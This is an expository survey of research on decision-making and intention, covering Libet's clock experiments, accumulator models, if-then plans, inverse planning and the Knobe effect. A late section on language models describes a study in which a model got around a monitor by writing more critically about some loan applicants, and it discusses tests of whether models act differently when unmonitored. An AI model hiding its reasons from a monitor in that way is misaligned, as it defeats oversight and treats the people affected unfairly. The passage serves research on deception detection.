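A programmer can read a program's intentions from its memory, but researchers who study people have to rely on indirect evidence, such as when a person says she decided, how quickly and accurately she responds, and the brain activity that electrodes or a scanner record. They have used this evidence to investigate whether deciding has separate stages, and whether a person is conscious of deciding before her brain starts to carry out the decision. These questions are easy to confuse, but they are independent, because a decision could have stages the person isn't conscious of, or have no stages and still be fully conscious.

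### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that the electrical potential at the top of the scalp drifts downwards for a second or more before people move of their own accord. They called this drift the *readiness potential*. The physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people are already aware of intending to move when the drift begins.

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, had students watch a spot of light that circled on a screen like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, a student could flex her fingers or wrist whenever the urge came by itself. She then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on her forearm recorded when the muscle became active. The researchers could not measure the readiness potential reliably in a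 single trial, so they averaged it over 40 movements.

The five students with usable data reported that the wish to move came about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. When they recalled no planning before any of the 40 movements, the readiness potential typically began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle activity, roughly 350 milliseconds before the reported wish. When they recalled some planning, it began about a second before the muscle activity, roughly 800 milliseconds before the reported wish. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a freely voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act.

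To check the clock, they also gave the students faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times. The students placed these about 50 milliseconds too early on average, and correcting for this would widen the gap. When the students also reported when they moved, they gave times about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active. An error of that size could not close a gap of 350 milliseconds, but it means the figure of 200 milliseconds is only approximate.

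It is more doubtful that the readiness potential marks a decision at all. *The performance of mind* points out that Libet's subjects had consciously formed the intention to move a finger before the potential began, and only the exact moment was still open. In Anscombe's and Bratman's terms, they had an intention for the future and had left one detail of the plan unsettled. So even if Libet was right about the timing, his result counts only against the claim that people consciously start each movement. It is not evidence against separate stages of judgement and choice, because the subjects had judged that they should take part, and had agreed to, before the clock started.

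### Predicting a choice seconds ahead

In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues, in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, reported a gap too long to be an error in reading a clock. They also gave volunteers a choice between two actions, pressing a button with the left or the right index finger. The volunteers lay in a scanner that measured changes in blood oxygen in the brain, and watched letters that changed every half second. They pressed when they felt the urge, then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. They pressed after 21.6 seconds on average, and in about nine trials out of ten they placed the decision within the last second before the press.

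The researchers used data from 12 volunteers to train a program to distinguish left presses from right by local patterns of brain activity, then applied it to scans from before the press. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, just behind the forehead, predicted the choice seven seconds ahead. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the activity itself may have come up to ten seconds ahead. Patterns in a region further back, around the precuneus, also predicted the choice. Predictions from both regions were right at most about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

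Such a modest success rate does not show that anyone had decided early. Suppose a volunteer leans slightly towards one hand, so that she uses it 60 per cent of the time, but decides only at the last moment. A scanner that detected this leaning perfectly would be right 60 per cent of the time, and so could a poor scanner detecting a firm decision. The volunteers' motor cortex contained no information about which hand they would use until around the time of the press, which suggests that they had not prepared a particular movement before then. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the study, said in a press release on the science news service idw that nobody yet knew where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person could still reverse a choice that these areas had prepared.

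The experiment provides some evidence that the brain settles which action to take and when to take it by partly separate processes. Soon and colleagues could predict about five seconds ahead *when* a volunteer would press a button, but mainly from activity in the supplementary motor area and the region next to it, near the top of the brain. The frontal and parietal regions that predicted *which* button she would press carried information about timing only just before the decision. The experiment therefore challenges the idea that a conscious decision comes first, but slightly strengthens the idea that a decision has parts.

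### How evidence adds up to a response

A different research tradition explains decisions by a running total. Suppose a woman watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Most of them flicker at random but some move steadily to the right, and she has to report which way they are going. An *evidence accumulation* model of her decision has four ingredients:

- The *drift* is the average evidence that she gains at each step. It is larger when more of the dots move together.
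- The *noise* is a random amount, positive or negative, that comes in with the evidence.
- The *bound* is the total at which she stops. She decides on "right" if the total reaches the upper bound, and on "left" if it reaches the lower one.
- The *response* follows the bound after a further delay, while her hand moves.

Let the drift be 1, let the noise add or subtract 3 with equal probability, and put the bounds at 10 and −10. Each step then changes the total by +4 or −2. If the total goes 4, 8, 6, 10, she decides on "right" after four steps. If the noise subtracts 3 five times in a row, the total goes −2, −4, −6, −8, −10, and she wrongly decides on "left".

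When the steps are very small, there are exact formulas for how often she is right and how long she takes. With drift *v*, bounds at *a* and −*a*, and noise of standard deviation *s* per unit of time,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²)),

average decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*s*²),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With *s* at 3, these give the following results.

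| Drift | Bound | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 99% | 4.9 |

Halving the bound makes her faster and less accurate, as people are when told to hurry. Doubling the drift makes her faster and more accurate, as people are when the dots are easier to see. Psychologists have fitted such models to choices and reaction times since Roger Ratcliff's *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978).

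In this model, one process produces her judgement, her choice and her reaction time. The total at any moment is the way she is leaning, the bound it reaches determines both her verdict and her choice, and the moment it gets there determines her reaction time. No further step is needed to turn the verdict into a choice, which is a difficulty for the idea that judging and choosing must be two events. However, the experimenters pay or praise people for reporting what they see, so nobody has a motive to judge "right" and answer "left", and a case like Sam's wine can't arise. The model also separates evidence from commitment, because a person can lower her bound without any change in what she sees.

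Recordings from monkeys seemed to confirm that the brain keeps such a total. Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen (2002) found cells in the parietal cortex whose firing climbed faster when the motion was stronger, but reached about the same level regardless of its strength just before the monkey moved its eyes to answer. However, when Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced this area with a drug, the monkeys judged the motion almost as well as before, so the cells may reflect the decision without causing it.

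### A threshold instead of an early decision

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene applied the running total to Libet's task in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012). A person in that task has no evidence about when to move, so in their model her total instead receives a constant push, *I*, from the demand to move at some point, together with random fluctuations in neural activity. The total also loses a fixed share of itself, *k*, at each moment. Without noise, it would level off at *I*/*k*, where the gain equals the loss. This level lies just below the threshold for moving, so a fluctuation has to carry the total across.

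The readiness potential could then result from the way researchers average the data. They line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. If someone averaged the temperatures in the week before each day a town reached 30 degrees, the average would climb towards the hot day even if nothing at the start of the week had made that day inevitable. Similarly, brain activity that happens to cross a threshold will usually have been rising just beforehand, but many similar rises fade without producing a movement, and the average leaves these out.

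Schurger and colleagues chose the strengths of the push, leak and threshold to fit how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They then interrupted people at random with a click that meant "press now". If activity fluctuates constantly, some clicks will come when it is already near the threshold, and these should get the fastest responses. As predicted, in the half second before the click, the potential was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. The difference can't have been preparation for the click, because nobody could predict it. Nor did the fast responses come later in the trial, which could also have explained the difference.

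On this account, the decision to move happens when the total crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. People in the experiment said they felt the urge to move at almost exactly that time. If this account is right, consciousness did not lag behind the decision in Libet's experiment, because the earlier activity was not yet a decision. Schurger and colleagues say their results show this is possible but do not prove it.

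Later work supports part of the account. In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) point out that the constant push contributes more to the total than the noise does. When they simulated the model, more than half of the movements came in the first five seconds, while the push was still raising the total. Without the push, the model no longer fitted people's waiting times. They also show that a total that climbs steadily, at a speed that varies from trial to trial, can explain the data about as well. The fluctuations therefore matter less than many summaries of the theory suggest. The push seems to correspond to what the students had agreed to do, which again makes an intention formed in advance important.

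Other findings suggest that activity before a movement is not just noise. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people skip a boring wait either when they chose or when told to. The brain signal became more uniform from trial to trial before skips that people chose. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that activity across the cortex predicted a lever pull three to five seconds ahead. Neither result shows that the decision is made early, because patterned activity can occur before the outcome is settled.

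A newer method uses a tone instead of a clock. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) told people to press a key whenever they liked, but to stop if they heard a tone and say whether they had been preparing to move. Earlier studies had found a readiness potential before the tone when people answered yes. Gavenas and colleagues separated out the trials in which people pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone because it was too late to stop. The readiness potential appeared only in those trials. When people stopped, it was no larger if they said they had been preparing than if they said they hadn't. So the early part of the readiness potential does not seem to mark the start of a conscious intention, and on Schurger's account it doesn't mark an unconscious one either.

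### Choices that matter

Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. They were *picking*, as when someone takes one of twenty identical tins, so their task might reveal little about decisions made for reasons. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared picking with deciding for reasons in the same 18 people. In each trial, the person saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or a right key. In some blocks, the key determined which charity would get a $1,000 donation. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key the person pressed. The participants had rated the charities' causes beforehand, so the researchers knew which choices should be easy.

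| | Real choice, easy | Real choice, hard | Arbitrary, easy | Arbitrary, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time (seconds) | 2.13 | 2.52 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Choices that matched earlier ratings | 99% | 83% | 54% | 49% |

People took longer over a real choice than an arbitrary one, and longer still when they liked both charities about equally. In arbitrary trials, their preferences made almost no difference. The readiness potential was clear before arbitrary presses, but absent or much weaker before real choices. Some of the tests for its absence were inconclusive. But the difference remained when Maoz and colleagues compared only the quicker real choices with the slower arbitrary ones, so reaction time probably doesn't explain it.

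Maoz and colleagues fitted choices and reaction times together with a model in which two running totals, one for each charity, race to a threshold of 0.3. In an easy real choice, the push and leak for the preferred charity were 0.23 and 0.52. Without noise, its total would level off at 0.23/0.52, or about 0.44, well over the threshold, while the other charity's total would level off at about 0.12. In an arbitrary trial, the two levels were about 0.45 and 0.40 and the noise was nearly three times as strong, so either charity could win. Maoz and colleagues suggest that in real choices, values drive the race and the race takes place in a different part of the brain. The electrode at the top of the head would then record a race that doesn't determine the choice, and would show no readiness potential.

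This is strong evidence against applying Libet's conclusion to decisions about careers or crimes. Maoz and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that people make such decisions consciously, because they never asked participants when they had decided. They also measured a later signal, which shows the brain preparing to move one hand rather than the other, and found that it was the same for both kinds of decision. Both kinds therefore seem to lead to the same stage of preparing to move.

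### Changes of mind

An experiment by Arbora Resulaj and colleagues, reported in *Changes of Mind in Decision-Making* (2009), suggests that people can still be deciding after they have begun to move. People watched moving dots and pushed a handle towards a target on the left or the right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move. Usually the hand went straight to one target, but occasionally it set off towards one and then curved round to the other. These changes corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them.

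The improvement had to come from evidence already seen, since there was nothing left to see. The brain takes a few hundred milliseconds to process what the eyes receive, so some of the last evidence reached the running total after the movement had begun. In the model that Resulaj and colleagues fitted, the total keeps changing after it reaches the first bound. If it then moves far enough the other way before a deadline, the person switches to the other choice.

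These results are evidence against the view that judgement ends before action starts. They are still consistent with commitment, because a small shift in the evidence does not make the hand change direction. The second bound gives the first choice some of the stability that Bratman attributes to intentions, though only for a fraction of a second.

A person can also call off a movement. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016), in *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements*, had people play against a computer that detected their readiness potential and signalled them to stop. They could cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began. So, at least for simple movements, the start of the readiness potential does not commit a person to moving, which answers Haynes's question about reversal.

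### Comparing actions or comparing goods

A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might compare them as places to cross and only then work out which way to turn the wheel. Or her brain might begin to prepare a left turn and a right turn at once and let the two compete. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek defends the second kind of view in *Cortical Mechanisms of Action Selection* (2007). He argues that because animals evolved to act in constantly changing surroundings, they work out which actions are possible and select one at the same time. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa argues in *Neurobiology of Economic Choice* (2011) that the brain assigns values to goods, compares them, and then plans a movement to get the chosen one. On his view, as on the faculty account, the choice between goods ends before the choice of movement begins, although no separate will makes it.

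Cisek and John Kalaska (2005) recorded cells in the premotor cortex of monkeys, an area that prepares reaching movements. Two coloured targets appeared in different directions, and a later signal showed which colour to reach for. While the monkey waited, cells for both directions were active. After the signal, those for the correct direction became more active and the others stopped firing. The activity during the wait could reflect two competing plans, but Cisek and Kalaska averaged over many trials, and the average would be the same if the monkey planned one reach in half the trials and the opposite reach in the rest. Brian Dekleva and colleagues (2018) recorded many cells at once so that they could follow single trials, and found only one plan at a time. The monkeys seemed to start with a plan to reach for the target they favoured and switch if the signal indicated the other one.

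Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) had monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, responded to the value of one of the juices on offer, to the value of the juice the monkey chose, or to which juice it chose. Their activity did not depend on which side the juice was on or which way the monkey had to look to get it. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues (2020) shifted monkeys' choices by stimulating this area with a weak current, so the activity apparently helps cause the choice.

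There is therefore good evidence that an animal choosing between drinks compares the goods, but the evidence for several simultaneous plans is weaker than it first appeared. Neither view is likely to cover every case. A traveller who decides the evening before to take the tunnel has clearly chosen it before any turns of the wheel were competing. Cisek's account better fits someone running downhill between trees, because she has no such gap between choosing and moving.

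### From deliberating to planning

Psychologists have also asked whether people think and behave differently once they have decided. Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer compared a decision to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon. Before deciding, a person is in a *deliberative mindset* and weighs whether to act, and afterwards she is in an *implemental mindset* and works out when, where and how.

In *Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets* (1990), Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Birgit Steller asked some students to weigh up an unresolved personal problem, and others to plan a project they had already decided on. All of them then completed unfinished fairy tales. Students who had weighed up a problem were more likely to have the characters do the same, and students who had planned a project were more likely to have the characters act. This fits the idea of two phases, but the students had also just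 practised one kind of thinking, and that practice alone might have carried over into their stories.

It is easier to test whether intentions change behaviour. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions and then measured what they did. They expressed the effects as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Intentions rose by 0.66 and behaviour changed by 0.36, so strengthening intentions does affect behaviour, but less than it affects the intentions themselves.

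Gollwitzer proposed to reduce the loss with *implementation intentions*, or if-then plans. A person who has resolved to exercise more might also decide "if it is Tuesday and I have finished work, then I will go for a run". In a 1997 study with Veronika Brandstätter, he asked students to write a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve. More than two thirds of the students who had chosen a time and place to write it sent it in promptly, compared with about a third of the rest.

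Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) found an average effect of 0.65 for if-then plans across 94 tests. *The When and How of Planning* (2024), a review by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer, covers 642 tests and reports averages between 0.27 and 0.66 for different kinds of outcome. Such averages may be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Guoxia Wang and colleagues (2021) reviewed a technique that combines if-then plans with imagining the obstacles to a goal. They found an effect of 0.34 and signs of publication bias, and warned that the true effect may be smaller.

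Large field trials are a tougher test, and their results are mixed. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) sent employees reminders about flu vaccination. The vaccination rate was 33.1 per cent in the control group and 4.2 percentage points higher among employees whose reminder invited them to write down a date and time. In a trial with 877 people, Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) found no benefit from having gym members schedule their visits for the next two weeks. Planning may help more with a single act that people tend to forget than with one they have to repeat.

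Where the plans do work, they are evidence that intention is more than judgement. In the Christmas study, both groups had the same task and presumably thought it equally worth doing, but one group had also decided when to do it. Writing the plan may simply have reminded them. However, Brandstätter, Angelika Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) found that people who had planned to press a key especially fast when a particular number appeared did so even while busy with a second task. A reminder explains this result less well. They seem to have decided consciously beforehand and then let the number trigger the action, much as a stored policy pairs a situation with a response. Libet's students may have done something similar when they agreed to flex a wrist and waited for the urge.

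## Inferring intentions from behaviour

Outside the laboratory, people usually work out what others intend by watching what they do. People start doing this in infancy. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues found that infants under a year old expect even a shape moving on a screen to take the most efficient route to its goal. An observer with that expectation can infer the goal from the route.

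### Running a plan backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turn this idea into a calculation. The observer has a model of how an agent gets from a goal to actions, and reverses it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for each goal and divides each result by their total. P(goal), the *prior*, is how likely the goal was before the agent did anything. P(actions | goal) comes from the model of planning. Baker and colleagues use a Markov decision process in which each step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal. The agent chooses by the softmax rule, so it usually takes the best step but sometimes takes a worse one.

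Suppose a neighbour watches the traveller walk through a town of square blocks. She is going either to her office, two blocks east and two north, or to a café three blocks east, and the neighbour thinks these equally likely. At each of the first three crossings she can go east or north. If one way is better for her goal, she takes it with probability 0.9. If both are equally good, she takes each with probability 0.5. She goes east, east again, then north.

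| Steps seen | Probability if going to the office | Probability if going to the café | Resulting probability of the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.5 | 0.9 | 64% |
| East, east | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 76% |
| East, east, north | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 26% |

Going east is a reasonable way to reach either place, but it is the only good way to start towards the café, so the first two steps favour the café. The turn north shifts the evidence towards the other destination. The conclusion also depends on the prior. If the neighbour knew that she goes to the café on four mornings out of five, he would still think the café more likely after all three steps, at 59 per cent.

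To compare this kind of reasoning with people's, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers animated dots moving through simple mazes, and described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked places. The animation stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. Another 16 volunteers saw longer paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The researchers correlated the average ratings with the predictions of four models.

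| What the model assumes about the alien | Correlation, judging as it moves | Correlation, judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Its goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It may visit a subgoal first | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with changing goals fits very well, but so does the crude rule in the last row, because most paths point clearly to one place. The two differed mainly where the wall in the maze had a gap. If an alien walked round the wall, it had passed up a shortcut to one of the goals, so it had probably not been going there. Even when the alien's latest steps pointed equally to two goals, people rated the goal without the shortcut nearly twice as likely as the other, while the crude rule gave both goals about the same rating.

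The experiment provides weaker evidence about how people recognise something as an agent, because the volunteers knew from the instructions that the aliens were intelligent and which goals they might have.

### What the observer assumes about the planner

The neighbour's conclusion about the traveller depends on how well he thinks she plans. The next table applies four assumptions to the same three steps, again starting from equal priors.

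| Assumption about the walker | Probability of the path if going to the office | Probability of the path if going to the café | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes a shortest route | 0.25 | 0 | Certainly the office |
| Takes the worse way one time in ten | 0.225 | 0.081 | Office, 74% |
| Takes the worse way four times in ten | 0.15 | 0.144 | Office, 51% |
| Takes the worse way one time in ten, and may be keeping to an old plan | 0.225 | 0.405 | Café, 64% |

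In the last row, suppose that until yesterday roadworks blocked the street just before the café, and a sign sent walkers north at the third crossing. The neighbour thinks it equally likely that the traveller planned her walk before or after she heard that the street had reopened. If she is going to the café and following the old plan, her three steps have probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. If she is going there on a new plan, they have probability 0.081, as before. The average is 0.405. The turn north therefore lowers the café's probability only from 76 to 64 per cent, whereas the observer in the first row would rule the café out.

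An observer who assumes perfect planning will misread anyone who sticks to a plan after its reasons have gone, as Bratman thinks sensible people often do. Modelling these mistakes as random slips works poorly, because people's mistakes have a pattern. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) build an observer that expects such mistakes. It assumes that the agent searches for a plan until it reaches a limit on effort, then sets off towards the most promising place it has found. The agent plans again only when it reaches the end of its plan or meets something the plan did not allow for. The observer tracks many hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and drops those that predict the wrong moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify these partial plans with intentions in Bratman's sense.

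One test of the observer used a maze where coloured gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. In one run, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can never reach the gem. An observer that assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the agent wanted something else, but both people and the new method inferred that it wanted the blue gem and had made a mistake.

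Over ten such paths, six of which contained detours or failures, the method's estimates correlated with people's at 0.89. The correlation was 0.51 for the usual method, which assumes good planning with random slips. On one path the agent turned back to fetch a second key, and the usual method still rated the gem it had just walked away from as the most likely goal, since a random slip can undo an earlier step. The size of the difference is uncertain because this was a pilot study with eight people, on paths chosen to show poor planning. The method also did fairly well on mazes that five people had played. Three quarters of the way through, its best guess among three gems was right 79 per cent of the time.

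### When many motives fit one policy

So far the observer has known roughly how the agent plans and has had to infer only its goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without knowing either. They suppose that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, and so can predict what it will do in every situation. They divide the explanation of that policy into a *reward function*, which specifies what the agent values, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skills and biases.

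The division is not unique. Let *R* be a reward function, and consider two programs of one line each:

```
take the action with the highest R
take the action with the lowest −R
```

If *R* is 7.6 for the bridge and 6 for the tunnel, the first program takes the bridge because it has the higher value. The second program assigns them −7.6 and −6 and picks the lower, so it also takes the bridge. The first program serves its values perfectly, while the second has the opposite values and gets every decision wrong. Because they act alike in every possible situation, further observation cannot tell them apart. A third explanation is that the agent has no values at all and its planner produces this policy whatever reward function it receives, in which case every reward function fits the behaviour.

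This ambiguity is much worse than the freedom that Savage's theorem leaves, because doubling all the traveller's utilities does not change her preferences, whereas reversing their signs reverses them. A robot meant to help her would consistently work against her if it used the wrong explanation of her behaviour.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that preferring simpler explanations does not help. Turning an explanation into its opposite adds only two minus signs to the program, so the two are about equally simple. The explanation without values is close to the simplest possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and this one contains little else.

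A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour probably has to be longer. It must specify which of her acts are mistakes and how large her biases are, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but do not prove it. They don't need this claim to show that simplicity fails, since the matching pair of opposites is enough.

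Yet people often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity and which they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption, that people are mostly competent at getting what they want, would rule out the agent that always fails. Baker and colleagues build it into their model, and the model's close fit to human judgements suggests that observers make it too, but does not prove it true of the agents they observe. One could also assume that people are right when they say they made a mistake. But such statements are unstable, because people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

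We could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If we could see that she calculated her chances from the cards alone, we would know that she wanted to win. But we would have to know that the part of her brain that seems to represent the cards really does represent them, which is hard to establish.

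Engineers can also get assumptions about likely goals from a system trained on human material. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling have a robot arm learn chores, such as standing utensils in a pot in order of size, from one to three demonstrations. Because many intentions could explain so few examples, a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, proposes plausible ones. A planner then scores how rational the demonstration would be under each. With a single demonstration, the robot succeeded 34 percentage points more often than with methods that used a similar model and a planner but did not infer intentions this way.

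### The chairman and the environment

Inverse planning finds what an agent was trying to achieve. If people judged intentions only in this way, their judgements should not depend on whether a result the agent foresaw but did not aim at was good or bad.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, found that people's judgements of whether a side effect was intentional depended on whether it was harmful or helpful. One group read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead, and the environment suffers. A second group read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", so the chairman's aim and indifference were the same in both. According to *The Knobe Effect*, a review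 of the research, about 82 per cent of the first group said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of the second group said that he did not help it intentionally.

The review lists replications with other stories, in other cultures and with children. Many Labs 2 (2018), in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, also found the asymmetry in a sample of several thousand. The asymmetry is therefore well established, though its explanation remains uncertain.

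In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe concludes that moral considerations influence what people count as intentional. Others think that people's idea of intentional action is morally neutral and that something else affects their answers. On this view, people may say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally because saying "no" could sound like excusing him. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood (2021) reported that the asymmetry disappears when people can first condemn him strongly enough, but other researchers dispute this.

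Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, offers a non-moral explanation. People see the harm as a cost that the chairman accepts to get his profit, and they think of costs as incurred intentionally. In Machery's example, a man orders the largest smoothie in the shop and is told either that the price has gone up by a dollar or that the drink comes in a commemorative cup. He doesn't care either way. People are more willing to say that he intentionally paid the extra dollar than that he intentionally got the cup, though neither act is wrong. Blame is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

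Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo (2010) defend an account closer to inverse planning, in which observers learn more about a person who breaks a norm than about one who follows it. If half of all chairmen would refuse to harm the environment and the other half don't care, a chairman who approves a harmful programme must belong to the second half, but one who approves a helpful programme could belong to either. This inference is sound in general, but Knobe's chairman says in both stories that he doesn't care, so people should learn nothing new about him from the harmful decision unless they doubt his word.

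Bratman holds that a person can do something intentionally without intending it, and fewer people say that the chairman *intended* the harm than say that he caused it intentionally. So the experiments are better evidence about how people use the word "intentionally" than about how they work out someone's aims.

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) tried to model both how people infer someone's aims and how they then judge the act morally. Earlier models inferred only beliefs and desires. The new model also inferred intention, by comparing what an act causes with what would have happened otherwise, and others have since developed this kind of definition for artificial agents. The researchers applied their model to trolley problems, in which saving people from a runaway train means that another person dies. If a man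 diverts the train from five people onto a track where one is standing, the death is a side effect, because he would have done the same had the track been empty. If he pushes someone in front of the train to stop it, the collision is a means to his end, because his plan fails without it.

The number of people on each track also affects what an observer should infer. A man who diverts a train from one stranger to another saves nobody on balance, so we begin to suspect that he cared which of them died. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that their model could account for people's judgements of both intention and permissibility in old and new versions of these problems. The model would class both the chairman's harm and his help as side effects, so it does not by itself explain Knobe's result. People seem to infer aims much as an inverse planner does, and then use further considerations to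 decide what to call intentional.

### Why language models are harder to read

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe what happens when an observer tries to infer the intentions of language models instead of people. They treat beliefs, desires and actions as linked, so that an observer who knows two can guess the third. For example, if a dog waits until its owner leaves the room before approaching a plate, an observer can assume that it wants the food and infer that it expects the owner to stop it. Hunger, fear and a few other drives are usually good guesses about what motivates an animal.

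Nobody has a comparable list for language models. One candidate goal is reducing the error that training penalised, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal aims to spread its genes. That aim may explain how the animal came to behave as it does, even if the animal never thinks about it. An observer therefore often has to infer a language model's goals and beliefs together from its actions alone, which is close to the situation in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

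We can often learn more about a person's intentions by changing what she believes and seeing what she does. If the schemer in the tunnel learns that his rival will not lose any time, he gives up the tunnel, and we know what he wanted. Language models' responses to such tests are harder to interpret because the same words can have different causes. When a model is told that circumstances have changed, it may change its belief, treat the new description as an invitation to play a part, or keep its belief and now have a reason to mislead.

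A model's words may be the only evidence of its intentions. If a man says that he is staying at home and we then meet him at the station, we learn that he intended something else. A model that only converses can produce contradictory statements in different conversations, but it does nothing else that would show which one to believe.

Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in studying models that act, for example by writing and running code. But more complicated behaviour has more possible explanations. They discuss an experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which a model learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have worked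 out how to hide its reasons, or only picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people.

One could tell the model that the monitor is off and see whether it starts to mention nationality. If it did, this would suggest that it had been taking the monitor into account, unless it was only role-playing a model that nobody is watching. If it did not, it might be acting from habit or might not believe that the monitor is off.

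## Defining intention from an agent's policy

One way to find out why a model acted as it did is to remove a possible reason and see whether the behaviour stops, for example by telling the model that its monitor is off. Computer scientists have turned this kind of test into definitions of intention. A belief-desire-intention program stores its intentions in memory, where a programmer can read them, but most trained agents have only a policy, and no part of it is labelled as an intention.

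### Fixing an outcome in advance

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe the agent's situation with a *causal model*, which consists of variables, including the agent's action, and equations that determine the value of each variable from the others. The agent also assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each complete outcome. We can use the equations to work out what would happen if someone set one variable by hand and let the equations determine the rest.

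To find what an agent intends to affect, we fix some outcome variables at the values its chosen action would give them, then recalculate the utility of the alternative actions. The agent intends to affect all of these variables if an alternative is now at least as good as the chosen action, and would not be if we fixed only some of them.

In one example, a man can take a job that will impress his girlfriend or one that will please his parents. Both pay $1,000. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and working costs him 1. The first job is worth 7, the second 6 and staying at home 0, so he takes the first job. If we compare it with staying at home, fixing the money makes staying at home worth 5, fixing his girlfriend's admiration makes it worth 3, and fixing both makes it worth 8. Only fixing both makes staying at home worth at least 7, so he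 intends both. But if we compare the first job with the second, fixing the admiration alone raises the second from 6 to 9, so he intends only to impress her.

The result depends on which alternatives we include, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave this choice open. They suggest using whatever the agent would do by default, or what other people expected or thought right. This is reasonable, because "Why did you take a job?" and "Why did you take that job?" have different answers. However, the agent's policy and utilities then don't determine its intentions until someone specifies a comparison.

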